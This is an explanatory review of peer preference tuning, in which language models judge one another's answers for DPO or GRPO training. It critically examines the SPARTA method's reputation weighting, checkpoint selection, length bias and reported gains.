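# Preference tuning between peer language models, and whether it improves what they write

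## What peer preference tuning is and the training methods it uses

Peer preference tuning trains several language models of similar ability by having them write answers to the same prompts, judge one another's answers and learn from the judgements. It is a form of preference tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model, after it has learned to produce fluent text, which of its possible answers people prefer. Human raters supplied those preferences at first. In 2022 developers began to take them from other language models, and since 2025 several research groups have used models no stronger than the one being trained.

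### One prompt through the loop

*SPARTA ALIGNMENT* (Jiang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) starts with ten versions of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each with extra training on a different kind of data. These ten form the pool, the group of models that answer, judge and learn together. Suppose a prompt asks for an explanation of why sunsets are red, written for a ten-year-old. Two models in the pool each write an explanation, and the other eight act as judges. A judge is a language model that reads a prompt, an answer and grading instructions, then returns a score (here out of ten) or picks the better of two answers.

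Suppose the judges' weighted average score is 7.5 for one explanation and 6.1 for the other. The program stores the prompt with both answers and marks the first as chosen and the second as rejected. This record, called a preference pair, shows which answer scored higher but not by how much. After a thousand prompts, training on the collected pairs updates the weights of all ten models, including the judges. The next round starts with the updated models, and Jiang and colleagues run eight rounds.

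For a maths problem, the pool doesn't need scores. Each model writes several solutions, and a program extracts the final answers and counts how often each appears. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, which training treats as correct although nobody has checked it. *Wisdom of the Crowd* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) counts the answers of four models together. *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) gives each model the majority answer of one other model, so that no model helps choose its own pseudo-label. In both methods, a solution earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.

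The usual training method is DPO for preference pairs and GRPO for rewards. Both use judgments to update a model's weights, and how each handles a wrong judgment matters a good deal for peer feedback.

### Bradley–Terry and DPO

A preference pair shows which answer won. To learn from it, a training method needs some link between winning and quality, and the usual link is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives each answer a hidden score $r$ and sets the probability that answer A beats answer B at

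$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Only the difference counts. Equal scores give A a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a second network, the reward model, so that its scores reproduce the raters' choices under this formula. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the language model close to a frozen copy of itself, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

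Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the second network is unnecessary. The best possible model $\pi$ under that penalised objective has a known form: take the reference model's probability for each answer $y$ to prompt $x$, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving the same equation for the reward gives

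$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The rescaling constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when Bradley–Terry takes the difference. What is left is a loss on the language model alone, for a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

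$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right].$$

The margin $m$ measures how far the model has moved towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one since training began. Each step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected answer, both with weight $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$.

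As an example of one update, suppose a model can give only two answers to a prompt, A with probability 0.60 and B with probability 0.40, and A really is better. Set $\beta$ to 0.1. At the start the model equals its reference, so $m = 0$, the loss is 0.693, and the weight is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. With a learning rate of 4 (unrealistically large, to make the change visible), the step adds 0.2 to A's raw score and subtracts 0.2 from B's. The log-odds of A rise by 0.4, from 0.405 to 0.805, and its probability rises from 0.60 to 0.69.

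If the judges wrongly mark B as chosen, the margin stays at 0 and the weight at 0.05, and only the direction of the update changes. The log-odds of A fall by 0.4, and its probability drops to 0.50. The loss doesn't depend on whether the judges were right, so a wrong label produces an update of the same size as a correct one.

That equality holds at the first step, but later the flipped label gets more weight. If correct labels have already raised the margin for A over B to 1, another correct label on this pair carries a factor of $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$, while a flipped one carries $\sigma(1) = 0.73$. The formula puts the most weight on pairs that the model orders differently from the label, which is sensible if the label is right. Rafailov and colleagues had reason to keep the weighting, since a version of the method without it could make the model degenerate.

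The harm from flipped labels depends on whether they follow a pattern. If judges mislabel one pair in five at random, each wrong label cancels a right one early in training, so the average update is three fifths as strong as with clean labels but still points the right way. Training gets slower and noisier. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) reported that DPO's results worsen once the noise is high, in tests on film-review text and on dialogues from the AI company Anthropic, and offered a corrected loss for cases where the flip rate is known. Mistakes that always favour the same kind of answer do not cancel, and no correction for random flips will remove them.

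Model judges make some random errors. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, had judges compare four answers two at a time and looked for cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the answers have any true order, at least one verdict in a cycle must be wrong. Even strong judges produced cycles in 5–9% of evaluations, with GPT-5.2 at 5.0% and DeepSeek-V3.2 at 8.2%. A judge with a steady bias produces no cycles, so these figures don't measure steady bias, the kind of error that matters most here.

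### GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) works from rewards instead of pairs. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper relative of PPO, the reinforcement learning method common in RLHF. PPO trains an extra network, typically about as large as the language model, to estimate how well an answer ought to do. GRPO drops that network, samples a group of answers to the same prompt, and uses the group's average as the yardstick. The advantage of answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, is

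$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token in the answer receives this advantage. Training makes the tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with limits on the size of each update.

Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a problem. Six end in 42, which is correct, and two end in 36. If the pseudo-label is 42, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If the peers voted for 36 instead, the advantages become −0.58 for each correct solution and +1.73 for each wrong one. As with DPO, the wrong label reverses the update, and each wrong solution is now reinforced strongly because wrong solutions were rare in the group. When all eight solutions earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the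 prompt provides no training signal.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all the answers score about the same. But leaving the division out weakens the signal from hard prompts where only a few answers are right, and those may be the prompts worth learning from. Under peer voting, these prompts are also risky, because a rare answer that matches the pseudo-label may be right or wrong.

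### Humans, teachers, the model itself, and peers

DPO and GRPO work the same way whoever judges the outputs. The first judges were people, in RLHF, which *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) traces to work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017. RLHF became the standard way to train chat models with OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022. InstructGPT set the sequence of imitation training, reward model and reinforcement learning, according to *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026). RLHF is expensive because it typically takes tens of thousands of human labels.

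The first large use of AI labels came in December 2022, when Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant at Anthropic to be harmless without human labels of harm. They wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution". A model criticised and rewrote its own answers to harmful requests, and the researchers trained on the rewritten versions. A model then picked the better of two answers according to a principle, and the researchers used its picks to train a reward model. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness. Bai and colleagues called the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment with the same title as the textbook, describes the change as replacing the probability that a human prefers one answer with the probability that an AI does. This raises the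 questions of how well the AI's preferences match people's and how their bias affects the trained model.

In most RLAIF since then, the labeller has been a teacher, a clearly stronger model. For example, Liu and colleagues used the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to judge answers from the 14- and 8-billion-parameter versions. According to them, AI judges that compare answers in pairs are now a core part of training leading models such as Kimi K2 and Nemotron 3. A model can improve under a teacher simply because the teacher is more capable. But the labeller does not have to be stronger. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) found that models trained with RLAIF beat an ordinary fine-tuned baseline even when the labeller was the same size as the model being trained, and even when it was the same checkpoint.

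That last case is self-feedback, in which one model judges or votes on its own answers. The best-known version is from *Self-Rewarding Language Models* by Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), who first trained Llama 2 70B on about 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of grading. They kept a grading example only if its ranking agreed with the human one. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer out of five, three times. The best and worst answers formed a preference pair for DPO. After two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge, had risen from 9.9% to 20.4%. Mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve, and the researchers concluded that the method mainly helps a model use what it already knows.

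Peers are the newest of these sources. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of model judges, divides its discussion of preference training into larger models as judges and models that judge themselves, with no separate heading for peers. In *Improving Large Vision and Language Models*, Hernandez, Shi and colleagues (2025) define peers as models of roughly the same capacity with the same training set, but rely on some being better at particular tasks. The line between peer and teacher is therefore blurry in practice, since a model that reads text in images well is a teacher to the rest of the pool on that task. Yang and colleagues trace the underlying idea to co-training, a 1998 method in which two learners with independent views of the same data label examples for each other.

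The main comparison for any peer method is therefore self-feedback, in which one model judges its own answers. Gains over the untrained model include whatever extra samples and extra training would have achieved without peers. Comparing with self-feedback that uses the same number of samples comes much closer to isolating what the peers add.

### The two reasons for using peers

Jiang and colleagues give the two usual reasons for using other models. A model favours its own answers when it acts as judge, and its sampled answers are too similar to learn from.

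There is good evidence that language models favour their own writing to some degree. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines self-preference as a model rating its own text above the text of others when human raters find them equally good, and reports finding it in leading models of the time. More recent work suggests the effect is much smaller. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took questions on which a judge's own answer was wrong or inferior and measured how likely the judge was to vote for it anyway. They then replaced that answer with an equally inferior one from another model and repeated the test. The judge often voted for the other model's answer about as readily as for its own. Across 16 models, uncertainty on hard questions accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about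 half of the experiments lost statistical significance.

Some bias remains after the correction, and in one model family it grows with size. On open-ended instructions, the corrected bias was about zero for the smallest Qwen2.5 models, 4.9 percentage points at 7 billion parameters and 11.9 at 32 billion. Peers should help reduce this remaining bias. They help much less with the larger part that the correction removed, because a peer of the same ability will often be just as unsure about the same hard question.

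Support for the argument from diversity is also mixed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended prompts. If every model had a distinct style, the 50 most similar answers to a prompt would all come from one model, but on average they came from about eight. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed several of that paper's central results and attributed much of the similarity to the answers sharing a prompt, although some of it remained under a stricter baseline. They also found that prompting alone reliably makes answers more varied, so a larger pool is not the only way to get variety.

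There is some evidence that varied answers train a better model. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that preference pairs drawn from many models and ranked by a judge beat pairs from two models of one family, where the larger model's answer always counted as better. That comparison changed both the number of models and the ranking method. A further test used no judge and ranked the models in coarse tiers by benchmark score. The wider mix still did better for most of the models trained, which suggests that diversity helped. However, the baseline was two models, not one model sampled many times.

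Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, ran a comparison closer to the one peer feedback needs. They built preference pairs either from the answers of six peers or from the target model's own answers, and in both cases a reward model chose the best and worst. Average scores on five general benchmarks were the same for both sources: 0.58 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.50 for Mistral-7B and 0.63 for Qwen2.5-7B. Training on the model's own answers led to fewer successful jailbreaks. The equal benchmark scores are weak evidence about writing, since these benchmarks mostly test knowledge and common sense, and scores barely changed with any data source, including the original labelled dataset. But because the peers only wrote answers and a separate model graded them, the experiment shows how to separate the two reasons a pool might help. A pool can supply better answers to choose between even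 if its members are poor judges.

The main worry about peer feedback is that models with similar training make the same mistakes, so a pool of them can agree on a wrong answer and then train every member to repeat it.

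## Two models compete and the rest of the pool judges

SPARTA guards against poor judgements by weighting each model's scores as a judge in proportion to its reputation, a number that rises when its own answers win and falls when they lose. Jiang and colleagues adapted the idea from Elo ratings, which rank chess players by their results against one another.

### From one prompt to ten updated models

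For each prompt, the program picks one model at random. With probability 0.6, it also picks the opponent at random. Otherwise, it picks the opponent from the five models whose reputations are closest to the first model's, on the theory that comparing closely matched models gives a more useful preference. Both models answer, and the other eight score each answer out of ten.

The judges have no reference answer to check against, and their instructions can give very little guidance. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (Hahn, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extends SPARTA and includes its judges' instructions, which call for a number from 1 to 10 and list no criteria.

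The program then averages the scores, weighting each judge by its reputation. If judge $k$ has reputation $R_k$ and gives answer $i$ the score $s_i^{(k)}$, the overall score is

$$\bar{s}_i = \frac{\sum_k R_k\, s_i^{(k)}}{\sum_k R_k}.$$

Suppose three judges have reputations 3, 1 and 1. They score answer A at 8, 5 and 5, and answer B at 6, 7 and 7. Weighted by reputation, A scores (24 + 5 + 5)/5 = 6.8 and B scores (18 + 7 + 7)/5 = 6.4, so A wins. With a plain average, B would win by 6.7 to 6.0. Two of the three judges preferred B, but the first judge's scores count three times as much as each of theirs.

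That helps if the first judge is better at judging. But models earn reputation by writing answers that win, and the method doesn't check whether the scores they gave as judges were right. If a model wrote well but judged badly, its scores would still count heavily.

As printed, Jiang and colleagues' algorithm counts a tie as a win for the second model, so two equally good answers still produce a preference pair with a meaningless label. Hahn and colleagues discard ties. This can matter a lot on problems with a definite answer, because about 41% of the maths duels in one of their pools were draws.

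At the end of the round, all ten models train with DPO on all the pairs. Each duel involves two of the ten models, so on average a model wrote one of the answers in only a fifth of the pairs it trains on. Other models wrote both answers in the rest, so for a weak model this can look a lot like learning from a teacher.

Jiang and colleagues say the method's inference compute is comparable to or lower than that of self-feedback methods, because each prompt needs only two answers. But each prompt also needs sixteen scores, and each round trains ten models, while self-feedback trains one.

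### The reputation update

After each duel between models $i$ and $j$, the program updates both reputations. For model $i$ the rule is

$$R_i \leftarrow R_i + \kappa\,(\bar{s}_i-\bar{s}_j)\,\tanh(\sigma_i)\,\max\big(|\Phi(z_i)-\Phi(z_j)|,\ \epsilon\big), \qquad z_i=\frac{R_i-R_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}.$$

The step size $\kappa$ is 1 in the experiments. The score gap makes a clear win count for more than a narrow one. The quantity $\sigma_i$ measures how unevenly the model's reputation has been changing recently, and the tanh term turns it into a multiplier between 0 and 1, so a settled reputation changes slowly. The last factor compares the two models' reputations using $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a reputation gap into an estimated chance of winning. The small floor $\epsilon$ stops the update from vanishing.

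As printed, this last factor doesn't give a model more for beating a stronger opponent, though Jiang and colleagues say it does. Since $z_j = -z_i$, swapping the two models only changes the sign of the difference, and the absolute value removes the sign.

Suppose the reputations differ by enough that $z$ is 1 for the favourite and −1 for the underdog. Then $\Phi$ gives 0.84 and 0.16, and the factor is 0.68. With the score gap of 0.4 from the example above and a $\sigma$ of 0.71 for both models, the winner gains 0.4 × 0.61 × 0.68 = 0.17, whether it is the favourite or the underdog. An Elo-style rule would replace the 0.68 with one minus the winner's expected chance, which is 0.84 if the underdog wins and 0.16 if the favourite does.

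The formula also gives odd results for evenly matched duels. If the two reputations are equal, the factor falls to its floor $\epsilon$, and the result barely changes them. Yet opponents are chosen partly to produce such matches. Hahn and colleagues, two of whom also worked on SPARTA, reprint the formula with the absolute value and set the floor at 0.01. A misprint therefore seems unlikely, though the code could differ from both papers.

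In chess, a favourite gains little by beating weak players, which is why ratings settle. Under the rule as printed, a leader keeps gaining reputation by beating weak opponents, and gains more as the gap widens. The tanh term is the main limit on this, because it shrinks the updates once a model's reputation changes by steady amounts. Jiang and colleagues observed that their ten models separated into upper and lower tiers, and compared this to social stratification. The formula would push a pool towards such tiers even if the models differed only slightly in skill.

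A second mechanism widens the gap further. From round two onwards, the program cuts the judging weight of one more low-ranked model each round. The lowest-ranked model in round two gets a weight of zero, the second-lowest in round three gets 0.1, the third-lowest in round four gets 0.2, and so on up to 0.6 in round eight. These cuts are permanent, whatever happens to the model's rank afterwards, so one bad round at the start can leave a model with no judging weight for the rest of the run. By the last round, seven of the ten judges have reduced weights. Even if all ten reputations were nearly equal, the other three would hold about 59% of the total judging weight.

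### Results on 12 datasets

The ten starting models differed in their extra training, which used data such as code exercises, chat logs and scientific text. Jiang and colleagues compared the result after eight rounds with the best of the ten starting models and with four methods that train a single model.

In self-rewarding, a method from Yuan and colleagues, a model grades its own answers. Meta-rewarding adds a step where the model also grades its own grading. SPIN trains a model to distinguish its own earlier answers from reference answers, so it needs correct answers for the training prompts. SPPO has the model compete with itself while an external reward model picks the winner. Unlike SPIN and SPPO, SPARTA's training used neither correct answers nor an external reward model.

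| Dataset | Best starting model | Self-rewarding | Meta-rewarding | SPIN | SPPO | SPARTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fixed answers (share correct)* | | | | | | |
| MedQA (medical exams) | .599 | .623 | .618 | .616 | .601 | .662 |
| NormAd, country | .688 | .699 | .692 | .684 | .688 | .688 |
| NormAd, value | .681 | .692 | .680 | .680 | .696 | .715 |
| NormAd, rule of thumb | .700 | .707 | .700 | .704 | .704 | .707 |
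| Knowledge Crosswords | .550 | .555 | .550 | .580 | .545 | .560 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | .778 | .777 | .779 | .782 | .785 | .813 |
| MATH, easy | .516 | .513 | .503 | .516 | .504 | .530 |
| MATH, medium | .389 | .376 | .385 | .369 | .369 | .396 |
| MATH, hard | .199 | .188 | .202 | .204 | .210 | .212 |
| TruthfulQA | .410 | .416 | .413 | .420 | .421 | .424 |
| *Scored by a language model (out of 10)* | | | | | | |
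| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.36 | 5.56 | 5.49 | 5.49 | 5.56 | 7.12 |
| COM² (common sense) | 5.27 | 5.74 | 5.47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 6.35 |

Jiang and colleagues count SPARTA as best on 10 of the 12 datasets. It leads on nine, ties with self-rewarding on one of the three NormAd sets (a test of cultural norms), and trails on two.

The size of the lead depends heavily on how the answers were scored. On Alpaca and COM², where Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored each answer out of ten against a reference, SPARTA beat the best baseline by 28% and 11%. On the ten datasets with fixed answers, its average lead over the best baseline was 0.8 percentage points. The GSM8K score rose from .785 to .813, or about 18 more correct answers out of 659. The Hard MATH score rose from .210 to .212, or about three more out of 1,269.

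The paper's headline result is an average improvement of 7%. Over all 12 datasets, the average relative gain over the best baseline works out to 4.4%, or 1.4% without Alpaca and COM². Comparing SPARTA with self-rewarding alone is the fairer test of what peers add, because self-rewarding uses no outside help. SPARTA leads it by an average of 1.6 points on the fixed-answer datasets, a real but modest advantage if the comparison was otherwise equal.

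The large gain on Alpaca needs a closer look because of how the test was set up. Jiang and colleagues trained with the chat template, the markers that show a model where the user's message ends and its own reply begins, but tested on Alpaca, COM², MATH, GSM8K and MedQA without it. Without those markers, a chat model may continue the question instead of answering it. In their example, someone asks which dog breed is smallest, and the original model first adds "What breed is the largest?" and a request to name three breeds in the middle. On a MedQA item, it adds five more answer options and never picks one.

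After training, the model answers both questions. The comparison is fair in that all the baselines were tested under the same conditions. But part of the Alpaca gap may reflect how well each method taught the model to reply when the markers are missing, an improvement that an ordinary user of a chat model would never notice.

Length probably plays a part too. When two answers reached the same final choice, Jiang and colleagues found that the pool consistently marked down the shorter one, although in one of their printed examples it favoured the more direct answer. The trained model's reply about dogs is much longer than the original model's, and it wrongly adds that some "non-breed dogs", such as the Italian greyhound, are even smaller than the chihuahua. The Italian greyhound is a recognised breed and is larger than the chihuahua.

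One of the MedQA pairs shows how a preference for detail can go wrong. The question is which condition most threatens a healthy five-day-old baby who gets only breast milk and no supplements. Both answers say anaemia from lack of iron. The right answer is rickets, because breast milk contains little vitamin D, while a full-term baby is born with enough iron for months. The judges chose the longer answer, which goes through the other options and argues that rickets is less of a worry. The pool is therefore trained on a confident argument for the wrong diagnosis. Jiang and colleagues present the pair as an example of the judges picking the more accurate answer, and in their note on it they describe the rejected answer as correct.

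Even so, accuracy improved more on MedQA than on any other fixed-answer dataset, from .623 for the best baseline to .662, so pairs like this one evidently did not outweigh the useful ones.

### Ten different models against ten copies

Most of these comparisons change the number of models, the source of the answers and the judges all at once. Jiang and colleagues also ran a cleaner test, keeping the pool at ten models but varying how many were distinct. The pool held one model copied ten times, two copied five times each, five copied twice each, or ten different models, and it always included the best starting model. Performance rose with diversity, and ten different models beat ten copies of one model by 18.5% on average across Alpaca, COM² and MedQA.

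Ten copies of one model judging one another is close to self-feedback, with the same number of answers, scores and training steps as the mixed pool. Comparing the two gives the paper's best evidence that having different models in the pool helps in a way that extra samples don't, but the comparison has limits. Gemini scored two of the three datasets. The test also changes the writers and the judges together, so the benefit could come entirely from more varied answers rather than better judging. And Jiang and colleagues pick the best model at the end, which helps more when the ten models differ than when they are nearly identical.

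Larger pools also did better. Going from three models to ten raised scores by 19.1% on Alpaca, 33.1% on COM² and 6.1% on MedQA. But it also raised the number of judges per duel from one to eight. The three-model pool was also deliberately uneven, made up of the models initially ranked first, fifth and tenth.

Hahn and colleagues saw no such trend with their extension of the method. On MATH, a pool of four models scored .875, six scored .880 and eight scored .865. The first two scores are too close to separate, and the largest pool did worst. They think a very large pool may dilute what each model learns from competing.

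The diversity that helps at the start also declines. Jiang and colleagues measured how much the ten models' answers to the same prompt differed, and compared this with ten answers from a single self-rewarding model. The clearest measure is the distance in meaning between answers, calculated from numerical representations of the text. Between the first and last rounds, it fell from .178 to .142 for SPARTA and rose slightly from .129 to .134 for self-rewarding, so the pool's lead shrank from .049 to .008. Two other diversity measures, based on shared characters and shared phrases, also fell, but Gemini's rating of diversity rose from 6.12 to 6.42.

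All ten models train on the same pairs, so some convergence is expected. This convergence weakens the argument for using a pool, because by round eight the ten models' answers are nearly as similar in meaning as ten answers sampled from one model.

### How much reputation contributes

Jiang and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and repeated the training on four datasets.

| Version | Alpaca | COM² | MedQA | GSM8K |
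|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 7.12 | 6.35 | .662 | .813 |
| No reputation updates | 6.17 | 5.49 | .647 | .765 |
| No permanent cuts to judges' weights | 6.63 | 6.10 | .651 | .781 |
| No random opponents | 6.04 | 5.73 | .654 | .779 |
| No preference for close opponents | 6.74 | 5.96 | .659 | .804 |

Without reputation updates, the GSM8K score drops to .765, below the best starting model's .778. On COM², the pool falls behind self-rewarding. If these numbers are reliable, using a plain average of peer scores hurt performance on school maths, and reputation updates prevented that.

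That reading is uncertain, partly because freezing reputations removes more than the weighted average. When every reputation is equal, the program can't use reputations to match opponents of similar standing or to choose which judges to cut. The table also gives only one score per version, with no repeated runs to show how much the results vary by chance. The GSM8K scores span nearly five points, while SPARTA leads the best baseline on that dataset by less than three.

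Removing random opponents hurt performance on Alpaca more than removing reputation did. This fits the idea that the method depends on varied match-ups, but fits less well with the original argument for pairing evenly matched models.

The more direct evidence on reputation is weak. Across the 12 datasets, the correlation between a model's reputation and its performance averaged 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. The highest correlation that Jiang and colleagues single out is 0.52, for Knowledge Crosswords, but with only ten models a correlation must reach about 0.63 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. "Performance" here also means how well a model answers questions, and nobody measured how well it judges.

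Such a poor guide to ability seems unlikely to improve the labels as much as the table suggests. The improvement may instead come from giving a few judges most of the weight, which could give the pool a more consistent standard to learn from even if those judges are no more accurate than the rest. It may also be random variation between runs. Giving the same weights to randomly chosen judges would help distinguish between these explanations.

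Reputation based on past performance may also fail to predict how a model behaves on new tasks, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *MiniRep*, a study of models that debate before giving a joint answer. SPARTA's results give some reason to worry, since the best model differs from task to task.

### Choosing the final model with labelled data

SPARTA's training uses no human labels or correct answers, but its reported results depend on them. Eight rounds with ten models produce 80 saved versions, or checkpoints, to choose from. For each dataset, Jiang and colleagues ran the candidates on a labelled validation set, chose the best one, and reported its score on separate test questions. They made the validation set by splitting the original test set in half, which gave them between 132 and 1,269 labelled items per dataset.

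Because the final test used different questions, the scores are not inflated by luck on the validation set. But it still took labels to find a good model among the 80 candidates. For someone without labels, the paper's introduction suggests deploying the models that end with the highest reputations. With an average correlation of 0.21, that rule would often pick the wrong model, and the results table doesn't include it. The choice matters because the best model can change. On GSM8K, the model tuned on answers from Gemini was best at the start, but the one tuned on Open Assistant conversations was best at the end.

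The best starting model had the same advantage, since Jiang and colleagues picked it from ten on the same validation data. It is unclear whether the four trained baselines did. Jiang and colleagues state that the training settings, number of rounds and number of prompts were identical, but not how they chose the final checkpoint. Even if they used the same rule, a method that trains one model for eight rounds has only eight checkpoints to choose from, while SPARTA has 80.

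Choosing from more checkpoints could by itself explain SPARTA's lead on fixed-answer datasets, which averages only 0.8 points over the best baseline. As a rough estimate, if checkpoint quality follows a bell curve, the best of 80 independent checkpoints is on average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of eight is 1.4 above. With a standard deviation of two percentage points, that is a two-point advantage. The real advantage must be smaller, because the 80 checkpoints are closely related and a validation set ranks them imperfectly, but less than half of those two points could account for the lead. The gains on Alpaca and COM² are too large to explain this way.

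A fair test would train ten separate self-rewarding models from the same ten starting points, save a checkpoint after every round, and choose among those 80 checkpoints with the same labels. It would take about as much training as SPARTA and differ only in having no peers.

### SPARTA in other pools

Later evidence on SPARTA is mixed. Hahn and colleagues ran it on three new pools as a baseline for their own method, again using labelled data to choose checkpoints. It had the best average performance of the existing methods they tried, ahead of debate, majority voting and a router trained to send each question to the most suitable model. They did not include self-feedback as a baseline, and their main table has no row for the best untrained model.

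A separate table fills that gap for one of the pools, a set of eight models from academic projects. The best untrained model scored .863 on MATH, .790 on HumanEval and .639 on MBPP (the last two are programming tests). SPARTA scored .853, .789 and .628. The differences are small enough to be chance, but there is no sign of a gain on any of the three. The paper's own extension, which picks the most informative prompts for each round and trains with GRPO, did somewhat better in the main results, with .884, .816 and .634. In the separate table, though, its scores after training on the same task were level with the untrained model's.

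That table also shows that training on maths problems raised the MBPP score from .639 to .963, while training on MBPP's own prompts had no effect. Hahn and colleagues read this as broad transfer from mathematical reasoning. In models this small, a jump of that size looks more like a change in how the scoring handled the answers, and it needs checking before anyone relies on it.

Feng, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested a version of SPARTA on two pools of three models in *MoCo*, a software library for combining language models. All three models in the first pool had extra training on specialised data. In that pool, SPARTA raised the score for code from .553 for the best single model to .789, and for maths from .774 to .859. A reward model's score for following instructions rose from 1.4 to 9.7. Question answering and safety got slightly worse.

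These are big improvements, but peer judging may not be the main reason for them. Model Swarms blends the models' weights and keeps the blends that do well on labelled data. It reached .763 on code and 8.5 on instructions in the same pool without any judging between models. The specialised training had probably weakened these models' general ability, and more than one method can restore it. Jiang and colleagues' ten models had the same kind of extra training, and their results have no row for the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Some of SPARTA's gains may therefore come from recovering skills the original model already had.

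The second pool held three general-purpose models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. SPARTA beat the best single model in all six areas, though in maths the score rose only from .834 to .843. Its code score rose from .614 to .798, but a router that sent each question to one of the untrained models reached .790, so choosing the right model from the pool was enough to get nearly all of that gain.

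With three models, each duel also leaves only one judge, so there are no scores to average and reputation has no effect on the result. Any gains SPARTA made in those two pools therefore did not depend on a panel of judges.

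## A panel scores every answer, and the role of stronger members

In SPARTA, two models answer each prompt and the rest only judge. In Panel-of-Peers, which Hernandez and colleagues designed for models that answer questions about images, every model answers every question and scores every answer. The three models share an image encoder and training data but are built on different language models (Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B). At the start, their average scores on 15 benchmarks are within about a point of one another, so they are peers by that measure.

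### From 45 answers to one pair

Each of the three models writes 15 answers to a question, such as where the car in a picture is parked. All three then score each of the 45 answers separately, with the name of the model that wrote it hidden. They give marks from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The program adds up the five marks, divides by 25 and averages the result over the three judges. The answer with the highest average becomes the chosen answer, but only if it reaches 0.85, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected answer.

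A round starts from about a million images with questions and yields about 300,000 pairs. Collecting them takes roughly 80 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 10 hours to train each model. The updated models then start the next round.

If the judges follow their instructions, the threshold selects for length and technical wording as well as accuracy. The instructions define a 5 for verbosity as highly detailed and verbose, and a 5 for complexity as expert level with specialised vocabulary. Both marks count towards the total. Suppose the right answer is "in spot 31". It can earn full marks for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, but if it gets 1 for each of the other two, it scores 17/25 = 0.68 and can't be chosen. Even an answer with full marks for the first three and a 3 for each of the others scores 0.84 and just misses the threshold. An appendix describes verbosity more sensibly, as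 a mark for the right amount of detail, but the judges see only the instructions.

### How SimPO differs from DPO

The panel trains with SimPO, a relative of DPO that Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, designed to work without a reference model. For a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w|x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l|x) - \gamma,$$

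where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. DPO's margin measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. SimPO's margin measures how likely the model now finds each answer, averaged per token. The constant $\gamma$ sets a lead that the chosen answer should have.

The difference matters because a model can satisfy DPO's objective and still give the rejected answer a higher probability. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO, the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. Averaging per token is also essential. A long answer has a low total log-probability because it has many tokens, so training on totals pushes the model to inflate the probability of long chosen answers. When Meng and colleagues removed the division by length, the model wrote longer and worse text.

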